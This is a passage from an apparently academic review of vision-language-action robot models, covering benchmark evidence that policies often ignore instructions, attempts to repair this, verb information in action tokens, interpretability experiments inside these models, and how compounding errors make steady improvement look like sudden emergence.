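| Unseen objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| Average over unseen objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Symbols ("push coke can on top of heart") | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Reasoning ("pick a healthy drink") | 16 | 46 | 43 |
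| People ("move coke can to the man with white hair") | 20 | 53 | 43 |

The Taylor Swift example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The test included three celebrities, with five trials each. The PaLI-X version succeeded in 8 of the 15 trials (53%) and RT-1 in 3 (20%). RT-1 had no obvious way of knowing who the celebrities were, so some successes were probably luck. The test with symbols used 50 trials and showed a much larger difference.

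### What came from the web and what came from the robots

Brohan and colleagues trained the PaLI-X version in several ways to find out what the web data contributed, then tested it on unseen objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The 5-billion-parameter model succeeded 9% of the time when trained from random parameters on robot data alone. Starting from a trained vision-language model raised this to 42%, and mixing web data into the robot training raised it only to 44%. Mixing in web data helped the 55-billion-parameter model more, increasing its success rate from 52% to 63%.

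The jump from 9% to 42% overstates the benefit of web data. A network with 5 billion parameters is far too large to train from scratch on one set of robot demonstrations. RT-1 has 35 million parameters and averaged 32% in the same kinds of test, so its score is a fairer measure of what a model can learn from robot data alone. Compared with RT-1, web training roughly doubled the success rate in unfamiliar situations and made almost no difference on familiar instructions.

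The web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements. Brohan and colleagues found that it could apply the skills in its robot data to new things but did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping an object by its handle. When told to push a pen, a version that pushed objects around a table went to the pen, but the pen then rolled off the table.

For the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift", RT-2 learns from web data to connect the name with a face, and from robot data to connect "move coke can to" with a way of moving. No demonstration contains both, so the combination resembles how Harnad's "zebra" combines "horse" and "stripes". Coelho Mollo and Millière object that SayCan's language model never changed in response to what the robot did. This objection applies only partly to RT-2, because training changes its parameters so that its words lead to suitable movements.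 However, training compares those movements with a person's demonstration rather than checking where the can ends up.

### When the instruction makes little difference

RT-2's tests used objects and instructions that were missing from the robot data. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, is the most common benchmark for later VLAs and is much less demanding. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes its four parts. LIBERO-Spatial changes the layout from task to task, LIBERO-Object changes the objects, LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene and changes only the goal, and LIBERO-Long combines these changes in longer tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by slight shifts in where the objects start. If a policy can identify the task from the scene, it doesn't need the instruction.

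Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA (an open model that outputs action tokens), π0 and π0.5 on a benchmark after changing its objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. On the original benchmark, π0 and π0.5 succeeded more than 90% of the time, and OpenVLA about three quarters of the time. When the researchers moved objects or changed the task slightly, success often fell to zero. The best result they highlight is π0.5's 38% success rate on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

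The individual failures are more informative than the averages. When researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a policy instructed to pick up the salad dressing picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, it closed the gripper on air. When the instruction was "xxx", it picked up the salad dressing as usual. These policies seem to have linked the scene to a movement toward a particular place, with little influence from the words "salad dressing".

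*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different method, and UniVLA is another open model.

| Model | Original | Reworded instruction | Changed object layout | Changed camera | Changed starting position of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
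| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average and by almost 50 for OpenVLA, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models are largely insensitive to language is too strong for the group as a whole. It fits OpenVLA-OFT better. A policy can succeed with a reworded instruction either because it interprets the new wording correctly or because it doesn't use the instruction, so they ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with no instruction as it did with the original one. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in view, success fell almost to zero, and the policy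 tended to carry on with the original task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the effect of removing the instruction in more detail.

| Model | With instruction, all four parts | Without instruction, all four parts | Without instruction, LIBERO-Object | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
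| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 56.6 | 10.2 |

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy that always did the same task would score 10%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored almost exactly that without the instruction and about 98% with it. They can therefore use language to choose among tasks they were trained on in a scene, and they do so when nothing else indicates which task to perform.

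π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT mostly failed to follow instructions they hadn't practised. Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but gave the models new instructions, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. The researchers recorded both whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the model completed the task, which separates choosing the wrong object from handling the right one badly. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the task in 13.2%. In 60.9%, it instead completed the task it had trained on in that scene. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7%, 0.4% and 78.6%.

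### Why a policy learns to do without words

Fang and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(movement | image, instruction) ∝ P(movement | image) × P(instruction | movement, image)

The first factor is how probable each movement is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits each movement. Suppose that in similar scenes, 19 of 20 demonstrations involved reaching for the soup and the other involved reaching for the tomato sauce, so that the image alone makes the soup 19 times as probable. The words "tomato sauce" would then have to fit reaching for the sauce more than 19 times as well as reaching for the soup to make the sauce the more probable choice.

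This predicts that a policy should do better when the object it trained on is absent. Across three models, removing that object raised the rate of touching the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20% to 40%. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer objects to bump into or confuse. But the result suggests that these policies partly connect the word to the object, and that a stronger habit often overrides this connection.

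When a policy ignores its instructions, the data are as much the cause as the network. If every training scene comes with one task, a policy that uses the instruction has no lower loss than one that doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires training to select a state because of what it is about, but training on such data doesn't favor states that connect "salad dressing" with salad dressing. Adding a few demonstrations of other tasks seems to help. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, then added up to two demonstrations of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each and 22 of 40 with two.

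### Attempts at repair

Fang and colleagues' own repair is called Counterfactual Action Guidance. It runs one policy with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

movement = a_image + ω (a_both − a_image)

Suppose the model would move the gripper 4 cm left, towards the soup, if given only the image, and 1 cm left if also given the instruction "pick up the tomato sauce". Counting left as negative, the instruction contributes +3 cm. Multiplying this contribution by ω = 1.5 gives a movement of −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5 cm, so the gripper goes right, towards the sauce. With ω = 3, it would go 5 cm right, which could be too far. Fang and colleagues found that large values of ω made the robot less accurate.

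With a separate image-only policy, the method raised π0.5's rate of touching the named object from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. π0.5 still completed the old task more often than the new one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, because the method had little difference to exaggerate. In the real-arm experiment, guidance raised π0.5's successes out of 40 from 3 to 8 with no extra demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one, and from 22 to 30 with two. Two extra demonstrations without guidance therefore worked about as well as one with it.

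Some other repairs are harder to assess because their tests don't require the policy to use the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0 succeeded in 26% of LIBERO tasks when every instruction was replaced with a generic command such as "do something", and in 62.5% with a method called Residual Affordance Steering. Since "do something" doesn't specify a task, the policy must have become better at guessing the task from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate the task, its success rate was only 5.4%. The method is useful when instructions are garbled, but this test doesn't show whether the policy follows clear instructions.

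*APT* (2026) describes training the action expert in advance, and reports success rates of 77.6% with LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions and 80.1% with its changed layouts. The paper treats the two results together as a sign of reliable instruction-following. But OpenVLA-OFT scored 81.5% and 77.1% on the same two kinds of change, even though it hardly followed new instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) proposes separating how movements are generated from how they are aligned with language, much like the two factors in Bayes' rule. Asking for a different object in an unchanged scene would test all these methods better than rewording the instructions.

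### What distinguishes one verb from another

Almost all of these tests change which object the robot should handle. Verbs had a larger role in developmental robotics, which tries to make robots learn somewhat as infants do. Researchers at the University of Hamburg built a child-sized humanoid robot called NICO and trained networks to translate between short descriptions and the robot's simple movements with toy cubes. The vocabulary was tiny, but the networks learned verbs together with the movements they described. By contrast, a VLA learns most of its vocabulary from web data before it trains on any movement data.

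Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, asked how much a robot's movements reveal about the verb in its instruction. They used BridgeV2, a collection of recordings of people steering a real arm, which people had labelled in their own words. After sorting the instructions by verb, they had 27,271 recordings and 17 verbs, including "push", "fold" and "flip". They trained classifiers to guess the verb from the arm's movements, from the first and last camera images, or from both, and estimated the mutual information between the verb Y and the classifier's input X:

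I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb before seeing the input, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With two equally common verbs, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a classifier always gives the right verb a probability of 0.8, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the input reduces the uncertainty by 0.68 bits.

The images contained 0.282 bits of information about the verb that the movements lacked, compared with 0.059 bits found only in the movements. The verb was therefore easier to identify from the change in the scene than from how the arm moved. "Fold" is the clearest case, because a folded cloth looks different from an unfolded one and the movements added no information. About two-thirds of the extra information in the movements concerned "move" and "put", which can leave the scene looking much the same.

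Li and colleagues conclude that vision alone can't capture everything about verbs, so the action data needs to align with language too. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that movements add 0.059 bits to a before-and-after pair of images. The classifier saw only the first and last images, while a video would also have shown the gripper's path and when it closed, so movements might add less to a full recording.

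### Losing the verb by compressing the movement

A robot produces many numbers per second, so many VLAs compress movements into a few tokens before training. The compression is usually designed to reconstruct the original numbers with as little error as possible, but it can still remove information that matters for verbs. For example, the gripper in BridgeV2 usually stays open for most of a "push". If the compressed version gets the arm's path right but the gripper's timing slightly wrong, the average error may be small, but "push" may be harder to distinguish from "pick up".

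Li and colleagues tested three methods of compressing movements: RT-2's bins, a method called FAST that describes a movement by its frequencies, and a VQ-VAE, a network that learns a set of codes for short stretches of movement. The original movements contained about 1.26 bits of information about the verb. All three methods lost some of this information, and stronger compression generally lost more.

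They then added a second aim to the VQ-VAE and called the result SALT. During training, a language model with fixed parameters receives the codes for a whole recording and has to write the instruction. Codes that lose the instruction's content raise the loss:

loss = reconstruction error + codebook terms + λ × (−log probability of the instruction)

Some of SALT's codes came to stand for particular verbs. One occurred almost only with "flip" (98%), and another mostly with "turn" (74%). The "turn" code also covered recordings labelled "lever vertical to front", a label that describes turning a lever without using the word "turn".

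SALT recovered only part of the verb information that the ordinary VQ-VAE codes lost. On a score that counts rare verbs as much as common ones, a classifier reached 53.0 with the original movements, 37.3 with the ordinary codes and 39.1 with SALT's. On plain accuracy, where common verbs dominate, SALT's codes matched the original movements, with 58.7% for SALT and 58.0% for the originals. Most of the remaining loss is therefore probably in the rarer verbs.

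The effect on robot control was much larger. Policies that differed only in their action tokens succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials with SALT, 42.7% with the VQ-VAE and 31.2% with FAST. The four tasks were to put a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket, and to stack one block on another. None required the policy to choose between different actions on the same object, so the success rates don't show that SALT made it better at following verbs. Writing the instruction requires nouns as well as verbs, and the codes may have improved because they preserved information about how to handle particular objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established why the better-organised codes help. They tested only one small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, in simulation.

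The finding also doesn't apply directly to π0, whose action expert never converts movements to tokens. It could apply to π0.5, which learns from FAST tokens in its first stage, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Nouns and verbs

Robot models connect nouns to the world better than verbs, mainly because they can often act on a new noun without learning a new movement. A policy picking up a strawberry for the first time can use web data to find it and a practised movement to grasp it. RT-2's results with unseen objects show that this can work, and π0.5 could sometimes pick up a cube or a small basketball that was missing from its fine-tuning data. But the connection between nouns and the world is often too weak to overcome a practised habit, and the connection may be even weaker for words about position. With three identical cups, π0.5 touched the left one in 20% of trials and the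 right one in 30%, after 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one with each of the others.

To follow a new verb, a robot needs to make a new movement. Captions and photographs may teach a model what wiping looks like and that people do it with towels, but they don't record how an arm moves while wiping. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, found a similar gap in 50 simulated tasks, where policies in unfamiliar situations often headed for a sensible goal but carried out the movement badly. *LexiconVLA* (2026) adds that VLAs usually learn to connect instructions with movements one whole task at a time, so a movement shared by several tasks isn't available as a separate unit. It proposes storing such movements as codes that a policy can retrieve, more like verbs that can be reused in different sentences.

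These results fit the view that part of what people mean by a word comes from acting, since web data improved RT-2's choice of objects but not its range of movements. They are weaker evidence that robot data has given VLAs the meanings of verbs. A policy could appear to understand "fold" or "put" by aiming for the right final scene, and in most benchmarks it could guess the action from the object. A better test would be to place a can in front of the robot and ask it to push the can, pick it up or turn it, then repeat the three instructions with objects with which the policy had practised only one of the three actions.

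## What have researchers found inside robot models?

A policy that reaches for the soup when asked for the tomato sauce may not have connected the words to the sauce, or it may have a connection that a practised habit overrides. Researchers can't tell which from behaviour alone, so they have started to change activations inside VLAs while the models control a robot.

### Why robot models are harder to study than language models

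A language model outputs words, so researchers can often name an internal direction after the words it makes more likely. The action expert in π0.5 outputs decimal numbers, which don't provide such a name. An internal direction that moves the gripper slightly to the left could stand for "left", "towards the bowl" or "away from the edge".

A robot's movements also change what its cameras show next, so small errors can grow. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in one layer of OpenVLA with an SAE's copy of them. The copy accounted for 99.9% of the variation, but success on the simulated LIBERO tasks fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA divides movements into bins, as RT-2 does, so a slight error can change which bin it picks. In failed runs the arm typically stopped, then stayed still because the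 next camera image looked the same. The same procedure did little harm to π0.5.

Robot trials are slow and expensive. A language model can process thousands of sentences in the time a robot takes to move one cup. Jin and colleagues ran most of their single-feature tests only five times per task, and tests on physical robot arms often have about ten runs per condition.

Memorisation can also make it unclear what a feature represents. Suppose the bowl was in nearly the same place in every demonstration. A feature that becomes active as the gripper reaches the bowl could represent the bowl, that place on the table or the point a third of the way through the task. Researchers would have to move the bowl to find out which. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Aiden Swann and others that uses activation statistics to sort SAE features into general and memorised ones.

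### Word meanings that survive robot training

Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward part with thousands of units. Its output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The activation aᵢ of each unit depends on the input, while its vector wᵢ stays fixed after training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared these vectors with the model's vectors for words to list the words each unit makes more likely. This method applies the logit lens to weights and shares its weakness of assuming that all layers use the same axes.

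Researchers sampled 180 units from π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, and 180 from PaliGemma, the vision-language model it started from. They counted a unit as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens followed a pattern. For example, one unit's top tokens included "tough", "strength" and "strongest". Interpretable units were about as common after robot training as before, even though π0-FAST outputs only movement tokens.

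These units might still have no effect on the robot's movements, so Häon and colleagues tested whether changing them would change what the robot did.

### Steering speed and height

The researchers first used OpenVLA on ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator. They chose 10 or 20 units whose top words concerned fast movement and held their activations at a fixed value throughout each run, then did the same with units for slow movement. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. The effect varied widely between settings, from 1.42 standard deviations to slightly below zero. These figures only compare the two edits, so they don't show whether the "fast" units sped the robot up or the "slow" units slowed it down.

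Häon and colleagues included runs without any edit in their tests on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. They trained π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The person steering the arm lifted the penguin to a low, medium or high position, but the instruction was always "place penguin in basket". For a second task, they recorded 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal at different speeds, with instructions that didn't mention speed.

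Strengthening six "low" units lowered the arm's path, and strengthening six units for "slow" and "safe" reduced its speed. Strengthening the "high" and "fast" units made little difference, as did strengthening six randomly chosen units. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect than strengthening the units. In the speed test, though, the arm carried out only the unedited model's movements, while the researchers calculated what the edited model would have done at each step. The result doesn't show how the robot would have behaved once its slower movements began to change the camera images.

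The height result is evidence of a link between a word and a movement. The penguin demonstrations never paired "low" with a low path, so the link must have come from earlier training, either on web data or on data from other robots.

But a control can have a label and a matching effect without meaning anything to the machine. For example, a lawnmower's speed lever may have a picture of a tortoise at the slow end, and moving the lever there slows the mower. The case for meaning is stronger for the VLA, because the label comes from the model's own word vectors rather than from a sticker. Still, if its "low" units carried the meaning of "low", they should also help it choose the lower of two shelves. Häon and colleagues tested only the height of one movement, and one set of random units is a weak comparison for such a small experiment.

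Jin and colleagues tried the same method with colours, which bear more directly on what a word refers to. They gave a π0.5 policy on a different arm the instruction "Approach the chips", with red and yellow chips on the table. Strengthening six "red" or six "yellow" units did not reliably move the gripper towards the chips of that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random units. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, so the policy could use colour words, but strengthening these units was not an effective way to control that ability.

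### Removing the instruction

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared the contributions of vision, language and the action-generating part of the network. It tested five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. The table shows success rates (%) with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

| Model | LIBERO-Object, correct | LIBERO-Object, empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct | LIBERO-Goal, empty |
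|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | – | – |

As in the benchmark studies, the models relied on the instruction most when several tasks shared a scene. Unlike other VLAs, SmolVLA needed an instruction even when the scene was unambiguous, and it never succeeded on LIBERO-Object without one.

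A model may need an instruction and still not follow its meaning. GR00T completed the original LIBERO-Object task in half the runs in which the instruction named the wrong object. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 runs. Robot demonstrations are a poor way to learn what "do not" means, though. A probe could identify the type of instruction from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy in every VLA. The networks therefore carry information about the instruction that often has little effect on their movements. But the probe doesn't show that they connect "tomato sauce" with a bottle, which is much harder than telling an empty instruction from a negated one.

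### Removing and replacing the other parts

All the models tested needed vision to succeed, and flipping the camera image horizontally or vertically reduced their success to zero. Setting the output of any one layer to zero also made X-VLA fail completely, and it did the same to GR00T when the layer was in the part that generates movements. This result is less informative than the flipping one, because a layer's output also contains what earlier layers passed on, and zeroing it erases that too. Removing a layer harmed SmolVLA less, but Grant and colleagues' method removed only part of each SmolVLA layer.

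Grant and colleagues also recorded PaliGemma's activations while π0.5 performed a task with the correct instruction, then inserted them into runs with no instruction. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6% to 80%. They take this as evidence that visual context dominates and can make up for a missing instruction, but it is better evidence that PaliGemma passes on the goal given in the instruction. PaliGemma processes the instruction as well as the images, and a LIBERO-Goal scene doesn't indicate which of its ten tasks to do, so the inserted activations must have supplied the goal.

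In their main experiment, the researchers recorded activations in π0.5's action expert while it performed one task, then gave the model a different scene and overwrote the expert's last two layers with the recording at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one. Random changes of the same size gave a rate of about 50%, as expected by chance. On a physical UR10e arm, the replay produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs and closed on whatever was there, even if the spot was empty.

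This experiment can't establish Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the policy learns movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Once a recording replaces the output of the last layer, nothing the network computes from the new scene can affect the movement. The robot would therefore repeat the recorded movement even if the policy could locate the object in both scenes. Without the replay, the policy on the UR10e moved the arm to the object's new position.

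Evidence from unmodified policies is more relevant. Zhou and colleagues found that VLAs often failed when objects were moved. Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up. They also cite a study by Quanyi Li, which found that π0 connects object names with the places where the objects were during the demonstrations. If so, π0 would link "salad dressing" to a spot on the table instead of a kind of thing.

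### Putting an instruction back

A later experiment by Grant and colleagues is better evidence that VLAs use language. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then changed only the activations in the vision-language part of the model. For π0.5, they added a single direction at layer 2 of PaliGemma. They calculated this direction from the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler.

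| Condition on LIBERO-Goal (π0.5) | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 |

The scene was the same for all ten tasks, so the added direction selected the task. Related edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

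In π0.5, the instruction seems to have its effect in the early layers. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5, but an initial search at layers 9 and 13 found no effect. Consistent with this, when Jin and colleagues set 16 random SAE features to zero in PaliGemma's first layer, success fell to 8% on LIBERO-Goal but only to 53–77% on the other three parts of the benchmark. The four parts rank in the same order by success rate when π0.5 has no instruction, so the damage may have mainly affected information about the instruction. The same change at layer 16 had almost no effect.

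π0.5 had practised all ten tasks, so the direction might only identify which task to perform, without carrying the meanings of the individual words in the instruction. If it did carry those meanings, researchers should be able to combine "bowl" from one instruction with "stove" from another and get the policy to perform a task it had never practised. Li's study of π0 came close to this by mixing the internal text states of two tasks, which made the robot join parts of their behaviour into a new task. This is some evidence of reusable parts, though they may be parts of movements rather than word meanings.

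### Tying features to events in a run

Jin and colleagues tried to label SAE features by what the robot is doing, without relying on the model's vocabulary. Their method has four steps:

1. Record 50 runs of each task and find the key moments in the gripper's path. These are the fewest points that straight lines can join while staying close to the whole path.
2. Group similar moments from different runs, using the camera images, the gripper's position and state, and how far the run has progressed. Groups found in at least half the runs count as events, such as grasping or releasing an object.
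3. Score every SAE feature by how much its activation peaks, rises or falls around each event.
4. Set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, while the policy controls the robot.

The score in step 3 measures change in a feature's activation, not its overall level. To look for a rise across three moments, the method takes the pattern (−1, 1, 1), subtracts its average and scales it to length 1, which gives weights of about (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). It then multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. A feature with activations (1, 3, 3) scores about 1.6, while one that stays at (5, 5, 5) scores 0 despite being more active. The actual method uses 11 moments.

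The table gives average success rates, in per cent, after Jin and colleagues removed one feature at a time. For comparison, they also removed features that were highly active throughout the task and features chosen at random.

| Part of the model | No change | Event features | Highly active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, PaliGemma layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
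| π0.5, action expert layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, the method found features that matter more than their activity suggests. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature made the run fail, so success rates are of little use for studying events there. In PaliGemma, no single feature mattered much. This is compatible with Grant and colleagues' finding that a single direction had an effect, because one direction can be spread over many SAE features. When they rebuilt a direction from 32 features at layer 5, it worked in 64 of 150 runs, compared with 74 for the original.

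### Do the features cause the events?

Removing the event features changes what the robot does, so the features affect its behavior. This doesn't show whether each feature causes the particular event it is labeled with. Removing a car's fuel, for example, prevents it from turning left, but only because the car can't move at all.

Jin and colleagues tested this by weakening or removing features both in the task that supplied the event and in a different task. In OpenVLA, the success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features therefore seem to be involved in manipulation generally, perhaps in reaching or grasping, rather than in one task's event. The events also include the robot's position and the time elapsed, so a feature with a high score could represent a memorised place or moment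 instead of grasping.

The SAE features were not uniquely important either. In a separate test at layer 17 of the action expert, weakening the selected feature lowered success from 99% to 77%. A change of the same size lowered it to 79.5% along one of the main directions of variation and to 89% along a random direction.

Strengthening a feature can be more informative than removing it, because damage to the model is less likely to change a movement in a specific way while the robot still succeeds. Jin and colleagues found two features in the action expert that made the robot lift the bowl an extra 6.1 and 7.2 cm when the researchers increased their activations by half, and the robot still completed every task. One of the two had been chosen at random, not by its event score. In a follow-up with another feature and 30 new starting positions, the robot lifted the bowl only 0.9 cm higher, or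 2.2 cm higher than when a random feature was strengthened.

The researchers then gave the policy an unrelated instruction that didn't involve handling objects. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs. Strengthening the follow-up feature did not make the policy lift the bowl higher. The feature could adjust a lift that the policy was already making for the task, but there was no sign that it could start one without the instruction.

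## When does steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Most results about robot models are success rates for whole tasks, and these can rise sharply even when nothing inside the model has changed abruptly. For example, a model may learn what "tomato sauce" refers to long before the robot can reliably put the sauce in the basket. If the robot then becomes slightly less clumsy, it may go from seldom succeeding to usually succeeding, so the jump doesn't necessarily mean that the model has just learned the phrase. Researchers have argued about the same problem in language models since 2022.

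### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near the level of guessing and then climbs steeply. In a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. The paper also lists Patel and Pavlick's test with directions, where only the largest GPT-3 model did better than guessing.

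The threshold for the same ability can differ between models. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

### The reply: the score creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In their model, the loss per token falls smoothly as networks grow. Since the loss is −log p, the probability of getting one token right is

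p = exp(−loss)

If an answer has n tokens and the researchers accept it only when every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

Suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves the loss per digit, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability of getting a digit right rises steadily, from 20% to 45%, 67% and 82%. The probability of getting all five digits of a sum right rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%, which looks like a sudden jump. The average number of wrong digits, n(1 − p), falls from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6 and 0.9, with no jump. Multiplying the digit probabilities assumes that the digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

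GPT-3 models seem to improve suddenly at arithmetic as they get larger if only fully correct answers count. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored their answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and the jump disappeared. Even under the strict score, testing with many more questions showed that the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also produced a jump on purpose. Small Transformers improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when success required classifying several characters in a row correctly.

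Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where errors can't compound. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold. With two options, a model's score on a question goes from 0 to 1 when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 49% to 51%. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. For LaMDA, the multiple-choice jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer.

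Schaeffer et al. limit their conclusion to some of the claimed abilities and say that language models may have others that are truly emergent. They re-examined arithmetic and BIG-Bench, not Patel and Pavlick's test, where an answer such as "left" is too short for errors to compound much. A jump on that test would need a different explanation, perhaps a threshold.

### A robot task with ten steps

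The same arithmetic applies to a model writing out a sum and a robot carrying out a series of steps, such as opening a drawer, finding a cup and grasping it. If each of ten steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰. The table also gives the average share of steps the robot finishes before its first failure, and the success rate if it can retry each failed step once. All the figures are calculated from the formulas.

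| Success per step | All ten steps | Average share of steps finished | All ten steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 36% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

When the robot's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, it goes from failing most multi-step tasks to completing nearly all of them. A rise from 50% to 80% is a much larger improvement at each step, but the robot completes few more tasks as a result.

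Retries change the shape of the curve. With k attempts, a step succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so one retry turns 90% into 99%. Most of the improvement then comes earlier and is more evenly spread. Without retries, an extra percentage point per step can add almost 10 points to the success rate of the whole task. With one retry, it never adds as many as 3. A longer task makes the curve steep again. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) estimates a success rate of 34% for a robot that has to insert two strawberries, with three attempts at each and a 30% chance per attempt. For six strawberries the estimate is 6%, though the robot is no worse at handling strawberries.

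The formula for retries assumes that the robot can tell when it has failed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, add a judge that classifies each attempt correctly with probability α:

success per step = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here r is the probability that the judge orders another attempt, rightly or wrongly. With p at 85%, ten steps succeed 20% of the time without retries. With up to five attempts per step, the rate rises to 82% if the judge is right nine times in ten, but falls to 14% if the judge is right only half the time.

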